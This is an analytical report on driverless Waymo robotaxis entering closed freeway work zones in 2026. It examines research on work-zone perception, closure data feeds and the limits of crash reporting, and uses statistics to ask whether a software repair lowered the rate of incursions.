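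Even the lowest violation rate in the table, 1.7%, would be far too high for a commercial service. Waymo said in May that its cars pass more than 10,000 construction zones a day, so that rate would mean about 170 violations a day. That is hard to reconcile with the thirteen incursions Waymo reported for the spring, even if many went unreported. The research is therefore more useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes Waymo's cars make than for estimating how often they make them.

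This work mostly does not cover driving at freeway speed. The ROADWork paths do not include timing, so Liu and colleagues could not test braking or reactions to other traffic. Their vision-language model took 0.7 seconds to identify the closed side and about three seconds to finish its path. A car at 65 miles per hour travels nearly 300 feet in three seconds, although the geometric part of the software would already have supplied a path by then. The team lists high-speed roads and night driving as subjects for later work. Night driving is especially important because more than half of the fatal US work-zone crashes in 2024 happened after dark.

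Sahu and colleagues let their software drive in a simulator, but its normal speed was only about 20 miles per hour. They compared four systems on 211 routes through work zones, and none completed more than 37% of the routes successfully. The team's own two versions had 45 and 47 collisions.

None of these tests puts a car at 65 miles per hour next to a closed lane with a truck braking ahead. The second failure Waymo named would matter most in roughly that situation, and the public has little information about it beyond the company's own description.

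### What Waymo has published about construction

Waymo knew about many of these difficulties before it opened its freeway service. Waymo (2023) described preparing its cars for cones of all colors and sizes, handheld signs, and lane changes without proper signs. It reported strong performance around construction sites but said it had more work to do.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a situation very similar to the Bay Area incursions. A car that encounters an unusual arrangement of cones may request help from a remote employee to identify which lane they are meant to close. The employee can mark a lane as closed or suggest a path. This helps only if the software registers uncertainty, not if it classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence.

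*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes 4,021 short recordings of rare and difficult situations from Waymo's driving, which Waymo had released by October 2025, a month before public freeway rides began. One of the eleven categories is construction, which covers closures that force a car to change its route, uniformed people directing traffic, and damaged road surfaces. To check how rare such situations are, the Waymo team searched about 6.4 million miles of driving. Automatic filters picked out 0.1% of it, and human reviewers kept 0.03% of the total across all eleven categories.

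Outside researchers use the recordings to test software. A program plans the next five seconds of driving and gets a score of up to 10 for how close its plan is to paths that human experts have rated. By October 2026, the best published score was 8.046, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026).

That score could hide serious mistakes in work zones because it averages all eleven categories and no plan gets less than 4, even one that turns right where every rated path turns left. A program that scored 8.5 on 95% of the scenes and drove into a closed lane in the other 5% would average about 8.3 and beat the record. Five seconds is also short for a freeway. At 65 miles per hour a car travels about 480 feet in that time, but the line of cones that closes a single lane is 780 feet long.

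The benchmark doesn't measure how Waymo's taxis perform either. For comparison, Xu and colleagues supplied a simplified model that uses only cameras and wasn't trained on Waymo's internal driving data.

### How news of a closure reaches a car

Road agencies can publish data on planned closures so that cars don't have to discover them by themselves. The U.S. Department of Transportation promotes a common format for this data, the Work Zone Data Exchange, for use by mapping companies, vehicle makers and others. One of its stated aims is to help automated driving systems navigate more safely. An entry can give the status of each lane, such as closed or shifting left.

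The format standardizes how agencies describe a closure, but the accuracy of the description depends on what they enter. In Colorado, most entries start as planned events recorded by staff at a traffic management center, according to ITE's *Connected Work Zone Verification and Validation Survey Results* (2025). The state then corrects them with data from the road. Connected arrow boards supply a more accurate location, and an entry stays active as long as the board is on, even if the crew works past the planned time. The National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) likewise found that such devices make feeds more accurate by adding information about work under way to information about planned work.

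Without these devices, somebody has to enter every change by hand, so a crew can be on the road before the feed shows it. If an update came ten minutes late and a Waymo car reached the closure every two minutes, five cars would arrive without a warning. Such a delay could help explain why several cars made the same mistake on one day, but so could a fault in the software they share.

Arrow boards help more with closed lanes than with closed entrance ramps, which often don't have one. Connected boards might therefore have warned the Bay Area cars on May 18, but they would have been less useful at the ramps in Phoenix.

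California's transport department, Caltrans, has long recorded freeway closures in its Lane Closure System, where crews report when they set up and remove each closure. In a newer project, Caltrans (2026) proposes standardized feeds of active freeway work zones to reduce crashes in which vehicles intrude on them, and mentions automated vehicles as well as human drivers. It is not public which of these sources Waymo uses, or whether the California closures its cars entered were listed in time.

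A car may be able to catch a late or wrong entry in the agency's feed by comparing it with what its sensors detect. Liu and colleagues suggest treating a disagreement between the two as a sign that the crew has changed the layout since the agency published it. The car could then slow down or ask for help. But if the feed is late and the software also misses the cones, both will show an open lane and the car will detect no disagreement.

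## How many incursions are known and what the numbers can show

Driverless Waymo cars entered closed freeway work zones at least 16 times in 2026, six times in Arizona and ten in California. These incursions happened on four dates, and all those on a given date were in the same metropolitan area, so they can be grouped into four episodes.

| Date | Place | Cars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 | NHTSA |
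| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 | NHTSA |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | NHTSA |
| November 5 | US 101 near Burlingame | 3 | Associated Press |

The true total is probably higher. In its November recall, Waymo reported eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. These eleven should include the Burlingame cars, whichever of the two November dates is correct. If each incident involved one car, the total for the year is 13 plus 11, or 24.

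Some of the 24 may not belong in the table, because some of the eight earlier incidents may not have involved road works. The three cars on November 9 did enter a work zone, so the firm count rises to 19 if they were different cars from those near Burlingame. If they were the same cars and the dates were mixed up, the count stays at 16.

Elliot Slade's ride in May probably adds nothing to the count, since his car was very likely one of the seven of May 18.

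The spring figure is also a minimum. KGO's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported "at least 13 instances", and Waymo told NHTSA that it had considered "other events" but did not describe them.

### What the reporting rules miss

Most public data on driverless cars concern crashes. NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report them since 2021. Waymo says on its safety data page that reportable crashes include any physical contact that allegedly caused damage or injury. But a car can drive between two cones, pass a crew and leave through another gap without touching anything, so an incursion may not count as a crash even under this low threshold.

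California's 2018 rules required even less reporting. According to the California State Assembly, companies did not have to give the DMV crash reports for cars on a deployment permit, although they sent them anyway. The DMV learned of cars stuck in traffic only through social media and the news.

In February, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) listed the reports the department wanted instead, and the rules adopted in April largely follow that list. None of these reports is designed to detect incursions.

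| Report | What triggers it | Would an incursion without a crash appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | A crash that meets the federal definition | No |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it | Only if the car gets stuck, and a closed lane may not count as active |
| System failure | A malfunction keeps the ADS from driving reliably | Probably not, if the ADS works but misjudges the lane |
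| Hard braking | The car brakes sharply and loses about 7 mph or more, where the limit is at least 35 mph | Only during testing, not in the taxi service |
| Police notice | An officer sees a traffic violation and writes it up | Only if an officer is there |
| Miles driven | All driving, as a total | No |

Hard braking might have been the most useful of these, because a car that enters a closed lane at 65 miles per hour and then detects a parked truck will probably brake hard enough to qualify. But the rule applies only to cars operating under a testing permit, and the taxi service operates under a deployment permit.

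Police notices also have gaps. The officer has to leave the notice with the car's registration papers, which is difficult if the car does not stop. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV relies on the company to forward the notice.

In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority complained to the state's utilities commission about driverless cars blocking streets. It warned that the known cases were probably a fraction of the total, since most reports came from late at night, when few people are around to notice. Many freeway closures also happen at night. A road crew would notice a car driving through its site, but no public source describes a rule requiring the crew's report to be sent to the DMV.

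### Why 16 incursions are not 16 separate tests

If 16 human drivers enter closed work zones, they mostly do so for separate reasons, such as being drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo's cars run the same kind of software and use the same maps, so whatever causes one car to enter a closed work zone is likely to cause the next one that arrives to enter it too.

Suppose one pass in 1,000 ends in an incursion and ten Waymo cars drive past each closure. If every car erred independently, the chance of five or more entering the same closure would be about 1 in 4 trillion. If instead all ten cars made the same error at one closure in 1,000, that chance would be 1 in 1,000. The average number of incursions is the same in both cases, but only shared errors plausibly produce days with five or seven incursions.

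When traffic lights went dark in the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Because a shared weakness can stop many cars at once, those stops shouldn't be counted as 1,593 independent failures. California's new immobilization reports must include whether several cars from the same company were stuck at once.

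It is less clear how many of the work-zone incursions were independent. The three Burlingame cars entered the same closure, but the five Phoenix cars of April 19 may have used different ramps. The 16 incursions therefore provide as much evidence as somewhere between four and 16 independent events, probably closer to four.

Human errors can also cluster, because a badly placed sign misleads many drivers and some follow the car ahead. One advantage of shared software is that a company that notices the first incursion can send every other car around the site. On at least three dates, Waymo either did not notice the first incursion in time or did not manage to reroute the other cars.

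### Whether the June repair lowered the rate

The public numbers are too small to settle whether the repair made incursions rarer. Start with the four episodes in the table. Public freeway service began on November 12, 2025, and Waymo restricted freeway driving on May 19, 188 days later. Three episodes happened in that time. From June 25, when the cars began to return, to November 5 is 133 days. At an unchanged rate, the expected number of episodes in those 133 days is

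$$\lambda = 3 \times \frac{133}{188} \approx 2.1$$

The table has one. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently at a steady average rate, and Waymo uses it for its own crash rates. The probability of seeing one episode or none is

$$P(0 \text{ or } 1) = e^{-\lambda}(1 + \lambda) \approx 0.37$$

If the repair had no effect, there was still about a 37% chance of a result this good. Even no episodes at all would have proved little, because the chance of that with an ineffective repair was 12%.

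It also helps to ask how well different repairs would explain a single episode.

| Effect of the repair on the rate | Expected episodes in 133 days | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 4.2 | 6% |
| None | 2.1 | 25% |
| Halves it | 1.1 | 37% |
| Cuts it by 90% | 0.2 | 17% |

One episode counts somewhat against the idea that the repair made things much worse, but it is about as consistent with a useless repair as with a very good one.

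Counting cars instead of episodes makes the evidence that the repair worked look stronger than it is, because it treats the seven cars of May 18 as seven unrelated incursions. At a rate of thirteen incursions in 188 days, we would expect about nine in 133 days, and the table has three. If the incursions were unrelated, the Poisson probability of three or fewer would be under 2%.

The episode calculation treats the earlier rate as known, although three episodes are too few to estimate a rate well. A test that allows for this uncertainty assumes that each of the four episodes was equally likely to fall on any day in the two periods. The later period makes up 41% of the days, so the probability that it would contain at most one of the four is 45%. Both periods also end just after an episode, which makes both rates look higher than they were.

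The cars' exposure, meaning how much they drove on freeways and how many closures they met, was not constant. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025) says the service opened to "select riders", and The Robot Report wrote that Waymo expected this group to grow in the following months. The service later expanded to Miami and Austin, and for about five weeks after June 25 the cars apparently drove the freeways without public riders.

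If the later period starts on July 29, when Phoenix riders got their freeway routes back, it lasts 99 days, and the old rate would give an expected 1.6 episodes. The chance of one or none at that rate is 53%.

Freeway miles would be a better measure than days, but Waymo doesn't publish them. Its driverless cars had covered 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June, an increase of about 51 million in three months, but neither total separates freeways from other roads. A single episode between June 25 and November 5 would be fair evidence of improvement if the cars drove at least 1.6 times as many freeway miles in that period as in the whole period before May 19. At the old rate per mile, the chance of one episode or none would then be below 5%. Growth on that scale is possible, given how small the service was at first.

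The least safe assumption is that every episode became public, and Waymo's November recall undermines it. If the Burlingame cars and the cars of November 9 count as two episodes, five other incidents remain, which could make up one to five more. That gives between three and seven episodes in the 139 days up to the DMV's order, compared with the 2.2 expected at the spring rate. Three would not be unusual at that rate. The chance of seven or more is under 1%, though it rises to about 8% when the uncertainty in the rate is included.

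The fuller count therefore removes most of the apparent improvement, and the rate may have been higher than in spring. Counted by car, there were eleven incidents in the autumn, compared with about ten expected at the spring rate. The comparison is uneven because the June recall covered only work zones, while the November recall covered all closed lanes, and freeway driving had probably grown. The repair may well have lowered the risk per mile, but showing this would require mileage figures that Waymo has not published.

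### What Waymo's crash statistics cover

Waymo reports that through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. By its estimate, that is 55 fewer serious crashes and 841 fewer injury crashes.

These figures compare Waymo with human drivers on surface streets. The human benchmark leaves out freeways because, Waymo says, it has driven only "limited miles" there so far. Waymo plans to report the two kinds of road separately once it has driven enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The data also end on June 30, five days after the cars began returning to the freeway, so they cover almost no driving with the repaired software.

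A suitable benchmark for freeways already exists, at least for fatal crashes. Waymo's researchers have calculated how often human drivers are involved in fatal crashes in the 50 largest US urban areas, with separate rates for freeways and surface streets, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. The rates vary widely by area, and on surface streets the rate in Memphis was 8.4 times the rate in Boston.

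Independent research supports Waymo's record in the city but has the same limitations. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an institute funded by American car insurers, used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, before the public could ride on freeways. It first removed about a quarter of the reports, including duplicates and cases where no real crash had happened. This is the right way to compare crash rates, but it would also exclude a near miss, even if a company had reported it.

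### How often human drivers do the same

Human drivers also enter closed work zones, and some of them kill people. Around 900 people a year die in crashes in US work zones, most of them drivers and passengers rather than workers. Many of those deaths happen in open lanes, such as when a car runs into the back of a queue, so the total doesn't measure how often drivers enter closed lanes. There appears to be no national count of human drivers who enter a closed lane and leave it without crashing.

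A fair comparison of Waymo's incursion rate with that of human drivers needs the number of incursions and freeway miles for each. Governments publish estimates of human freeway miles, and Waymo's incursions are partly known, but figures for Waymo's freeway miles and human drivers' incursions are missing.

The incursion rate per freeway mile depends heavily on the share of Waymo's miles driven on freeways, illustrated here with two invented shares. All thirteen spring incursions happened between April and June, when Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles. If 5% of those miles were on freeways, there was one incursion per 195,000 freeway miles. If 20% were, there was one per 780,000. An American driver covers very roughly 4,500 freeway miles a year, so these rates correspond to one incursion in about 43 years of driving or one in about 170. Many people could believe that an ordinary driver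 mistakenly enters a coned-off lane once in 43 years, but once in 170 years might be better than most drivers manage.

Waymo said in May that its cars safely pass more than 10,000 construction zones a day, but that figure can't be used to calculate the rate of incursions per freeway closure. It apparently covers all roads, and most of the zones were probably on city streets, where cars drive more slowly and closures look different. Over 188 days, it would amount to nearly two million passes and about one incursion for every 145,000, but the rate per freeway closure could be far higher.

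### Low crash rates and near misses

Waymo has relied on its crash record in earlier disputes, Potter reported, and the record supports a serious argument against the freeway ban. None of the known incursions injured anyone. Without freeway service, some passengers will switch to human-driven cars, which crash more often. Others will take Waymos on city streets, which have more intersections and pedestrians. In March, Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If the freeway service contributed to that reduction, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents.

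Waymo's estimate is weak evidence of the benefit lost on freeways, because it comes from a comparison on surface streets, where its cars are still allowed to drive. Waymo's freeway crash rate could be excellent, but the company has not published it, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate that loss.

Even an excellent crash rate across all freeway miles would be weak evidence that road workers are safe, because most of those miles are driven in ordinary traffic. The DMV restricted Waymo because its cars had failed repeatedly in freeway work zones. Crash data also leave out near misses, so a trip in which a car passes a worker at speed and misses by a yard is counted as safe.

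Nor does the absence of collisions so far prove that incursions are fairly harmless. Suppose that one incursion in six would hit something. The chance of 16 without a collision would be

$$\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^{16} \approx 0.05$$

So a collision rate a little below one in six is still compatible with the record, assuming the cars' outcomes are independent. If the outcome depends mostly on the site, for example on whether a crew is working near the gap in the cones, the record contains only four trials. Even if half of all such sites led to a collision, four in a row would have no collisions about 6% of the time.

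Crash statistics will not settle this quickly, even with more driving. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles to measure its effect on traffic deaths overall, and road workers account for a small fraction of those deaths. Records of every closure its cars passed or entered would give an answer much sooner, without waiting for someone to get hurt.
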